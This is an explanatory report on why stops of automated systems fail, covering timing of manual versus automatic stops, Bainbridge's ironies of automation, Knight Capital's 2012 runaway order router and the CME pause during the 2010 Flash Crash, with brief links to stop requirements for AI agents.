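# Failures to Stop Automated Systems in Time: The Documented Cases and What They Imply for AI Stop Requirements

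## What it takes to stop an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that does its task without a person directing each step, such as a conveyor belt, an autopilot, or software that sends orders to a stock exchange. A *stop* is any action, by a person or a device, that ends or suspends what the system is doing. The people who run a system usually have some means of stopping it, such as a button, a valve, a typed command, or a device that cuts in by itself. Accident investigators have found that someone had switched off the means of stopping, that it had broken, or that the crew had never heard of it. In other cases, the stop came too late or there was none.

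The cases come from a trading firm, a stock market, two self-driving cars, two airliners, an oil rig and factory machines whose safety guards workers had disabled. Two more, from 2026, involve AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools to take actions. Each case has an official investigation or a first-hand technical account behind it. Investigators rarely write up a shutdown that went as planned, so these records can show how stops fail but not how often. The trading pause during the 2010 Flash Crash is included as an example of a stop that worked. These cases matter to lawmakers who want AI systems to have a stop, because emergencies like these are the real test of a *stop requirement* (a rule in law, regulation or a binding standard that a system must be capable of being stopped). The record for AI is still short, and most of the experience of building, testing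 and losing a stop comes from ordinary machinery.

### Four steps and two lengths of time

A stop takes four steps. Someone or something has to notice the trouble, decide that it calls for a stop, carry the stop out, and wait for it to take effect, since a train brakes over a distance and a large valve needs time to close. The durations of the four steps add up to the *time needed*. The *time available* is the interval between the first detectable sign of trouble and the point after which a stop no longer prevents the harm. A stop succeeds only if

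time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out + time to take effect < time available

Engineers can estimate how much time will be available to respond to a fault, and how much time a person will need, before anything goes wrong. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, marks points on the timeline of a fault. At T0 the plant needs a safety system, and at T1 the operator gets a signal that it does. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition, which the plant reaches at T4. If a person has to start the system, they must detect and diagnose the fault, plan a response and act between T1 and T3. ONR expects plant owners to work out the time available from engineering models of the fault, and the time a person needs from task analysis, simulation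 or observation.

The time counted for an operator's response depends on when the clock starts. ONR starts it when the operator learns of the problem, but notes that the association of Western European nuclear regulators starts it at the event that set off the fault. If the instruments take ten minutes to show a leak, the two clocks differ by ten minutes. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, starts the clock at the alarm. Counting from the first *detectable* sign is stricter on the people and the instruments, because a crew who overlook a reading for ten minutes have used up ten minutes of the time available, whether or not an alarm ever sounded.

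Noticing a problem also requires someone to be there. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has a staffing assessment (HSE 2001) in which the assessor records the longest time a control-room operator spends away from the room. The assessor then asks whether an unrecoverable situation could develop in less time than that, and how an alarm would reach the operator outside.

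Operators must also be able to act in time consistently. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. Completing an action in time on one attempt out of three shows that it is feasible, but a reliable action is one that different crews can repeat, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. The NRC therefore wants spare time beyond what a drill shows is needed, because drills leave out some of the delays an operator may face in a real fire, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or being on the far side of the plant when the fire starts.

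### An overfilling tank

In a hypothetical example, a pump fills a tank at 10 litres a second. A float switch sounds an alarm when there is room for another 1,500 litres, so the tank would overflow 150 seconds later if nobody shut the valve. The operator is on the telephone. The level gauge looks normal, and splashing has set off the float switch twice this month, so he spends 90 seconds working out which instrument to believe before he walks to the panel and shuts the valve. If the float switch were connected directly to the valve, it could shut the valve without him, after a two-second delay to prevent splashes from triggering it.

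| Step | Operator shuts the valve | Float switch shuts the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 s | 1 s |
| Decide | 90 s | 2 s |
| Carry out | 45 s | 1 s |
| Take effect (valve closes) | 20 s | 20 s |
| **Time needed** | **185 s** | **24 s** |
| **Time available** | **150 s** | **150 s** |

The operator does nothing foolish but is still 35 seconds late, so at full flow 350 litres spill onto the floor, whereas the float switch works with 126 seconds to spare.

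The valve takes 20 seconds in both columns because an automatic device removes only the time the operator takes. With a pump three times as fast, the time available drops to 50 seconds, and the operator would fail even if he noticed and decided instantly, since the walk and the valve together take 65 seconds. With a pump ten times as fast, it drops to 15 seconds, less than the valve takes, so the automatic design fails too. Only a faster valve, a bigger tank or a slower pump would help.

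### Automatic and manual stops

The operator's action in the example is a *manual stop*, which happens only if a person decides to make it and carries it out. The float switch provides an *automatic stop*, which a device triggers when a preset condition is met, without a human decision. A manual stop still depends on devices. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* describes it as a chain of a sensor, an alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator then uses. The stop fails if any part of this chain fails.

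Nuclear regulators prefer automatic safety systems for fast faults. ONR's principle is that safety systems should start automatically when a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes. ONR explains the figure as a design rule, not a measurement of how quickly people react. It rests on the premise that operators are most likely to err just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. For the same reason, ONR wants operators to be able to start a safety system early but unable to switch off one that is correctly responding to a live signal. It allows exceptions where the decision is trivial. For example, a crane driver may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes if they are already in control of the load, face only a few possible faults, and would respond to all of them by stopping the crane.

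HSE guidance on safety-related systems puts the chance that an operator fails to act on demand at roughly 1 in 10 typically, and 1 in 100 at best. IEC 61508, the main international standard on electronic safety systems, has four grades of reliability. The lowest covers devices that fail on demand between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, and the highest covers those that fail between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 100,000. On HSE's figures, a person at their best reaches only the top of the lowest grade.

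The case for keeping a person in the chain rests on judgement. Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) argues that human response can be a great safeguard, because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down a plant unnecessarily. In the tank example, the operator spends his 90 seconds on this judgement, which is worth having only where there is enough time for it.

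### Stopping is not always safe

Shutting the valve works in the example because a full tank sitting still harms nobody. A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, and for much machinery that means standing still with the power off. How the machine reaches that state also matters. Schneider Electric's guide to safety terms for motor drives distinguishes a stop that simply removes power, leaving the motor to come to rest uncontrolled, from one that slows the motor at a set rate before removing power. A fast-spinning machine could coast dangerously for a long time after the first kind of stop but come to rest within seconds with the second.

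Other systems are safe only while they keep running. If the tank in the example supplied cooling water to a furnace, closing the valve would prevent a spill but cause a worse accident. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it lands, so a pilot who switches off a malfunctioning automatic function still has to fly the aeroplane. Stopping the automation in such systems means handing control to a person or another device, and it succeeds only if that person or device can do the job.

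### Two ways for a stop to go wrong

A stop can fail to act when it should, and it can act when nothing is wrong. The engineer Derek Fowler sets out how the two combine in his account of the standard, Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. Take the reduction in risk that a perfectly reliable safety device would bring. From this, subtract the risk that comes back whenever the device fails to act, and then the risk that the device creates by acting wrongly:

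actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − loss from failures to act − loss from wrong actions

A safety device that acts when it shouldn't can create a danger that would not otherwise have existed, as when a train brakes hard for no reason and throws passengers to the floor, whereas one that fails to act leaves people with a danger they would have faced anyway. A stop or alarm that comes when nothing is wrong is called a *nuisance stop*. Even a harmless one interrupts production and frustrates people.

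With given equipment, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose the tank's owner lowers the float switch so that the alarm sounds with room for 2,500 litres. The time available rises to 250 seconds, and the operator now succeeds with 65 seconds to spare. But if ordinary fills often come near that mark, the alarm will also ring on ordinary days. Jones and Hansman's *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* describes the same trade-off in collision warnings for cars. An earlier warning gives the driver more time but is more often unnecessary, and frequent unnecessary warnings reduce the driver's trust. Distrust then lengthens the deciding step, which uses up some of the time gained by the earlier warning. It also gives people a motive for a *bypass*, the deliberate disabling of a safety device.

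Adding sensors gives a designer more control over the balance between missed stops and nuisance stops. Suppose a single float switch misses 1 real overfill in 100 and trips wrongly on 1 ordinary fill in 100, and that switches fail independently. With two switches, either of which can shut the valve, the system misses only 1 overfill in 10,000, but nuisance stops nearly double to about 2 in 100. If the valve closes only when both switches agree, misses rise to about 2 in 100 and nuisance stops fall to 1 in 10,000. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes this trade-off for industrial shutdown circuits and notes that many plants use three channels and act on any two. In the tank, that arrangement reduces both errors to about 3 in 10,000. Spending more on sensors can therefore reduce both errors, as long as the switches fail independently.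 The figures no longer hold if one frozen pipe or one lost power supply disables all three.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why operators become less able to do their part in stopping an automated system as the automation improves. It starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

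People are often slow to notice when an automated system fails. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, but someone must also notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until the trend is beyond control.

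Deciding what to do also becomes harder. Bainbridge observes that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation at a moment's notice lacks that preparation and must act on minimal information. Carrying out the response is harder too, because physical skills fade without use, and an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The task also calls for more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process when the operator takes over. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

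Her advice on stops depends on how fast a failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can run without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within seconds, without warning, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she holds that nobody should build the process.

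Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that draws on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and does not measure how often manual stops fail. She calls people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and she does not argue for removing them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her reasoning by treating the variability of human performance as an asset, without which few of the usual training, procedures and design fixes would work. The blog series *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to office work in which AI agents do the job while a person monitors them and may step in. Her paper is directly relevant to that arrangement because it points out that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules when the computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information.

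## Knight Capital's order router (2012)

Knight Capital was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the program and lost over $460 million. Bainbridge argued that failures which unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, but Knight relied on engineers looking for a bug.

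The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated the failure, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the main record of it. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order was meant to establish which rules Knight had broken, so it has a lot of detail about the firm's controls and little about what the engineers were thinking or who finally decided to disconnect.

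### A retired function and a reused flag

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading platform, divided them into smaller "child" orders, and sent these to exchanges and other trading venues according to how many shares were available there. For a parent order to buy 1,000 shares, the router might send out ten child orders of 100 shares each. It has to stop when the purchases add up to 1,000, so it needs a counter to keep track of them.

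Knight's order router, SMARS, once had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, and nobody retested the function. If activated, Power Peg would now send child orders without limit.

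According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the test was missing because the 2005 change broke Power Peg's automated tests and engineers deleted them, since nobody used the function any more. The account draws on insiders and describes itself as second- or third-hand.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for individual investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Engineers wrote new code for SMARS to handle these orders, which would be activated by a flag, a yes-or-no marker within each order. They reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. A "yes" would start the new code on servers that had it, but would start Power Peg on any server that did not.

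Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. According to the SEC, SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the code to one of them. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. *The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different version, in which one of ten servers was down for maintenance and a faulty installation script skipped it but reported success. In both versions, one server kept the old code and nobody knew. The SEC's version is more likely to be right because its investigators worked from the firm's records.

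### The morning of 1 August

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. As SMARS processed customer orders for early trading, an internal system began sending emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

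Counting from the first detectable sign, Knight had 89 minutes before its first unwanted trade. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique of the SEC order on a blog about web operations, questions whether 97 emails is a significant number, since engineers everywhere receive automated messages that they have learned to treat as noise. That is a fair defence of the people who got the emails. It also explains why the 89 minutes did not help them, because a warning does not prompt a response if nobody has been told to act on it.

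When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the parent orders as filled but could not pass this on to SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per parent order and nearly 1,500 trades a second.

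People noticed the problem almost at once. The SEC found that senior Knight staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening. In the days after the event, Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced reported in the newspaper article *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the opening bell, and that some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers.

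Knight then relied mainly on its technology staff to find the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, they first suspected the firm's newer trading algorithms and switched them off. Debug logs later led them to SMARS. Since the router had just received new code, they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working.

The rollback spread the fault from one server to all eight, because the old code on the other seven included Power Peg and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Kitchen Soap points out that most engineers would try going back to the last version that worked, and it is hard to blame Knight's staff for doing so. But rolling back only helps if the old version is safe, and here the old version had the fault.

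When Knight stopped the orders, it had net long positions (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short positions (shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy) of about $3.15 billion in 74 stocks. Its trading also moved market prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

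### Why none of the controls acted

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most of them were upstream of SMARS, in the customer interface and the order management system. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so those controls had no errors to catch. The error arose later, in SMARS, the last program an order passed through before it reached the market.

SMARS itself had a price limit that blocked orders from going out at a price more than 9.5 per cent worse than the best one on offer when the router received them. The limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for use in the opening auction, which included all 212. It would also have done little about a router that was sending far too many orders at ordinary prices. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Such a control could have detected the problem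 without any information about Power Peg, because 212 orders had gone in and thousands of times as many trades were coming out.

Staff watched the firm's positions on PMON, a system that tracked trades after they had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and had no connection to the systems that sent orders, so it could not stop trading. It also did not display each account's limits, so staff had to be watching the screen and already know a limit to notice that Knight had exceeded it. PMON fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports on 1 August inaccurate.

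The unwanted positions collected in the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. Every surplus Power Peg trade was of this kind. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, and the positions grew to thousands of times that amount. The breach did not stop trading because Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

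Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS if it misbehaved, and no guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The lack of guidance probably mattered more because the staff didn't know at first that SMARS was at fault. SMARS accounted for one per cent or a little more of US share trading, against ten per cent for the whole firm, so cutting off the router alone would have interrupted only a fraction of Knight's business. But until somebody traced the fault to SMARS, the only certain way to stop it was to halt everything. That is an expensive decision for an engineer to make on his own authority, so people would understandably keep looking for the bug in the hope of avoiding it.

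Knight had already built automatic stops for other systems. The SEC mentions in a footnote that Knight automatically shut down certain strategies of one of its trading groups when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data from a weekend drill when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system so that it would stop quoting prices after a trade went through, but did not consider whether its other systems needed something similar.

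### How quickly an enforced limit would have worked

The SEC's figures allow a rough estimate of what the $2 million limit would have done if Knight had connected it to the router. The long and short positions add up to $6.65 billion, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds, so

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 s ≈ $2.5 million a second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 s

At the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in about a second.

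The pace was slower at first than the average. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was only 12 per cent above its recent average in the first minute, 116 per cent above in the third, and six times greater at its peak at 9:58. If positions first built up at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would have tripped after about 8 seconds. At a hundredth of that rate, it would have tripped after about 80 seconds.

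The estimate makes other simplifications. The $6.65 billion is the position that remained at the end, and SMARS traded more than that if it both bought and sold the same stock. The estimate assumes all the positions went into the 33 Account and the running total was accurate, which PMON's was not. It also allows no time for the stop to take effect, although child orders already at an exchange could still have been filled. Knight's existing position limits did not count orders that were out in the market, so a better limit would have counted orders as they left the router. Correcting for all this might add seconds, or perhaps a minute or two, to the estimate, compared with the 45 minutes Knight actually took.

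It is unclear whether Knight could have operated under an enforced limit of $2 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) reported that its market-making business traded an average of $16.7 billion in US shares a day in the third quarter of 2012. That is about $0.7 million a second over a trading day of six and a half hours, so $2 million was less than three seconds of ordinary business. The 33 Account held only a small part of that trading, but the SEC does not say how often it went over $2 million on a normal day. If it did so regularly, an enforced limit would have caused nuisance stops and given staff good reason to raise it or switch it off.

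As the table shows, Knight could have raised it considerably. In the last column, the loss is assumed to grow in proportion to the position.

| Limit | Time to reach it at the average rate | Time at a tenth of that rate | Loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 s | 8 s | $0.14 million |
| $20 million | 8 s | 81 s | $1.4 million |
| $200 million | 81 s | 14 min | $14 million |

If Knight's limit had been able to block orders, the firm would have lost only about 3 per cent of what it did, even with the limit set a hundred times higher. Whether the limit could block orders mattered far more than its exact setting.

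### The rule Knight was already under

US law already required Knight to have controls like these. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers the means to do so. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, as well as erroneous orders, including those that look like duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

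The rule took effect for share trading on 14 July 2011, except for the clause on capital thresholds. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2011) postponed that clause to 30 November 2011 to give firms more time to develop and test their controls. The whole rule had been in force for at least eight months when the router failed.

Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls before the rule took effect. Staff compiled an inventory of the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied with the rule. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Such an inventory can show that existing controls work without showing that they are sufficient.

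Knight's later reviews were no better. Its written description of its controls omitted whole trading desks for months, and staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed. In March 2012, the chief executive, Tom Joyce, signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule but did not state that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error Joyce had not noticed and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and they also believed that Knight complied.

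Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, how it linked capital limits to order entry.

Kitchen Soap argues that phrases like "reasonably designed" let regulators judge controls by their outcome, since Knight's controls were apparently adequate on 31 July and inadequate a day later, although they had not changed. This objection is reasonable for some of the SEC's findings. The SEC held that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the accident, but the need for one is much easier to see afterwards than it was at the time, when a missed server was one of many things that could go wrong. The objection is weaker for the capital limit, because the rule required Knight to reject orders over a threshold, and Knight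 had no firm-wide control that could do so on 31 July either. An inspector could have found this before the accident.

The SEC's findings on capital thresholds are arguably the most useful part of its order, although the same critique dismisses them as having little value for explanation or prevention. A limit on positions would have ended the trading whatever had caused it, whereas a second technician would have caught only this particular mistake.

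### Who pulled the plug, and when

In the days after the accident, other traders, who were used to having a single command that halts trading, were puzzled by the delay in stopping Knight's system. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him. Markets Media reported that Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel took the delay as a sign that Knight's kill switch "either was lacking or failed".

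*The Knight Capital Disaster* describes a third possibility, that Knight did have a kill switch and somebody used it when "the call was made" at 10:15 to shut down trading for the day. If that is right, the stop itself was quick and Knight spent nearly all of the 45 minutes deciding to stop. If Nazarali was right, the staff may also have had to work out how to stop. Neither the SEC order nor the trading data settles the matter. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell sharply after 9:58 but came close to normal only at 10:15, and none of the published accounts explains the drop.

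There may never be a fuller account of what the engineers knew at each point. Kitchen Soap observes that the SEC had no need to reconstruct this, and that trading has no independent accident investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes. The blog also questions whether a written procedure could have helped the engineers, because diagnosis under pressure depends on practice and improvisation. That is probably true of diagnosis, but the SEC's complaint was that nobody had told the staff when to disconnect, and that can be written down in advance. For example, staff could follow an instruction to disconnect if the 33 Account passes a set figure and nobody can explain why within two minutes, even if they have not found the bug.

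### Rescue and merger

Disconnecting SMARS prevented further trades but left Knight holding billions of dollars in unwanted shares, whose prices could keep moving against it. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's positions at a discount. Knight first put its loss at $440 million, but by October it reported $457.6 million in trading losses, or $461.1 million with related costs.

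Knight told investors in a filing that there had been "substantial doubt" about its survival (Mondo Visione, *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems*, 2012). On 6 August it raised $400 million by selling preferred shares convertible into about 73 per cent of the company at $1.50 a share. Knight's shares had closed at $4.05 the previous Friday, down more than 60 per cent in a week. In December it agreed to merge with Getco, another trading firm, which had outbid Virtu Financial (WatersTechnology, *Knight Capital and Getco Complete Transformation to KCG*). The two combined as KCG in July 2013, and Joyce left that month. Virtu bought KCG in 2017.

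In response to the accident, Knight hired IBM to examine how it developed software and appointed a chief risk officer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims*. By late September 2012, the four largest US stock exchanges said they were ready to set up kill switches that would cut off a member whose trading exceeded a set limit. Such a switch halts one firm while the rest of the market keeps trading, unlike the market-wide pause of the 2010 Flash Crash.

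Kill switches are now common inside trading firms too. In *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, Min and Borch (2022) found from 189 industry interviews that firms typically have one that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Capital limits remain a weak point. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, lists limits set at unreasonable levels for a firm's business among its examiners' findings in its *Market Access Rule* guidance.

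## The trading pause in the 2010 Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next quarter of an hour. The fall reversed when a device at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in one contract for five seconds. The pause was automatic and immediate, whereas Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop a single program in 2012. The main record is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

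### A contract on the whole stock market

A futures contract pays out according to the price of something on a later date. The E-mini S&P 500 contract follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, at $50 for each index point. With the index at around 1,100 that afternoon, one contract was worth about $55,000. A seller of E-minis gains when the index falls, so a fund that owns a lot of shares can protect itself against a fall by selling E-minis instead of the shares.

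The E-mini trades only on CME's Globex, an electronic exchange. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, it does more than any other US index product to set the price of the stock market. Changes in its price affect share prices through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If the E-mini falls below the value of the shares in the index, arbitrage traders buy E-minis and sell either the shares or an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund that holds the shares and is itself traded on an exchange. The ETF called SPY tracks the S&P 500.

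### A program that sold by volume

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the group as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 9,000 in the next.

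Trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. The CFTC and SEC found that in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds) traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume that the sell program used to set its pace.

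FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors with a lasting reason to sell sold about 80,000 contracts net, while those with a lasting reason to buy bought about 50,000. That left some 30,000 contracts for traders who hold positions only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the accounts that usually do this never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so most of the rest must have gone to arbitrage traders, who passed the selling on to the share market. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

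The day after the staff report came out, CME Group issued a press release rejecting the idea that the program was to blame. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5 per cent of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. Total sales include every resale between high-frequency traders, so that percentage understates how large the fund's selling was relative to the few buyers who kept their contracts. The US government later alleged that fake orders placed by a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues, working from the full record of orders, thought this highly unlikely and judged the staff's explanation consistent with the data.

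### How Stop Logic works

The last part of the fall came from stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each order adds a sale to a falling market, and when buyers are scarce, that sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next one.

CME already prevented any one stop-loss order from selling more than 3 index points below its trigger price, but its sales could still trigger another order at a lower price, and so on. Stop Logic is designed to interrupt this chain. Before stop-loss orders trade, the exchange's software checks whether they would move the price more than a set distance, which for the E-mini was 6 points, or about half a per cent. If they would, the matching engine (the program that pairs buyers with sellers) makes no trades for a set time, five seconds for the E-mini. Traders can still enter, change and cancel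 orders, except for market orders, which accept any price. Trading then restarts with an auction like the one that opens each day, which sets a single price from all the orders collected.

*Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), testimony by CME's chief executive, describes the last second before the pause almost order by order. At 2:45:27 the E-mini was trading just under 1,070, and several sellers took it down to 1,062. That triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,060.25 and set off others that took it down to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts then pushed the price to 1,056, where more orders were waiting. Stop Logic then paused trading.

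The price fell the final 6 points in 5 milliseconds, as about 400 contracts traded. At that pace, the remaining buy orders, for 1,050 contracts, would have been filled in about 13 milliseconds. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, so only an automatic stop could have interrupted the chain at that point.

During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and more buy orders came in. Trading reopened at 1,056.75, slightly above the low, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

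The fund's program kept running until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, at more than twice the earlier rate. The faster selling did little visible harm because there were now enough buyers. Stop Logic halts trading in the market without stopping the programs that trade there, so it doesn't need to identify the program causing the trouble. It shares this feature with the position limit that Knight never connected to its router.

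### Shares that kept falling

Many individual shares and ETFs kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. These prices came from stub quotes, which SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade association, describes as placeholders. Firms that had to quote a price at all times could enter one so far from the market that they expected nobody to trade on it. When the real orders ran out, only these quotes were left to trade against. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

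The existing market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. Earlier in the day, a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index would have halted trading, but by the time of the crash only a 20 per cent fall would have done so. The index fell by just under 10 per cent.

The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trading in individual stocks, but it applied only on that exchange. Orders went to other exchanges that had no similar mechanism and often had fewer buyers. Donohue gives times for three companies, which the table lists alongside the E-mini.

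| | Paused or slowed at | Lowest price at | Lowest price came |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini (one exchange) | 2:45:28 | 2:45:28 | at the pause |
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | 2:47:15 | 83 s after |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | 2:47:54 | 104 s after |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | 2:45:47 | 4 min 49 s before |

Donohue presents all three as shares that kept falling after New York slowed trading in them. The times he gives support this for two of them, but 3M had passed its low almost five minutes before the slowdown. Even so, the E-mini's pause had an advantage over a pause on any single stock exchange. All E-mini trading takes place on Globex, so when Globex paused, traders could not sell E-minis anywhere else.

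### Did the pause cause the recovery?

The main evidence that the pause helped end the price decline is its timing. The regulators' slides from May 2010 (CFTC and SEC (2010)) contain the line "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality". The exchange's records also show a plausible mechanism, since further stop-loss orders were waiting at 1,056 when trading paused.

CME had reasons to favour this account, since it was defending its market before regulators and recommending that other exchanges adopt devices like its own. Its claim also grew stronger. In June, Donohue said Stop Logic had "positively influenced" the recovery. By October, CME described the pause as "ultimately leading to the market rally that restored equilibrium in the equity markets".

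The timing of the recovery is weaker evidence that the pause worked than it appears. Stop Logic acts only when a price has moved very far very fast, and such a price often bounces back anyway because it has become a bargain. SPY, which had no such pause, began to recover at about the same moment as the E-mini. The pause may have helped both, since arbitrage ties their prices together, or something else may have caused both recoveries. Accenture also recovered within minutes without an effective pause, although only after falling to a cent.

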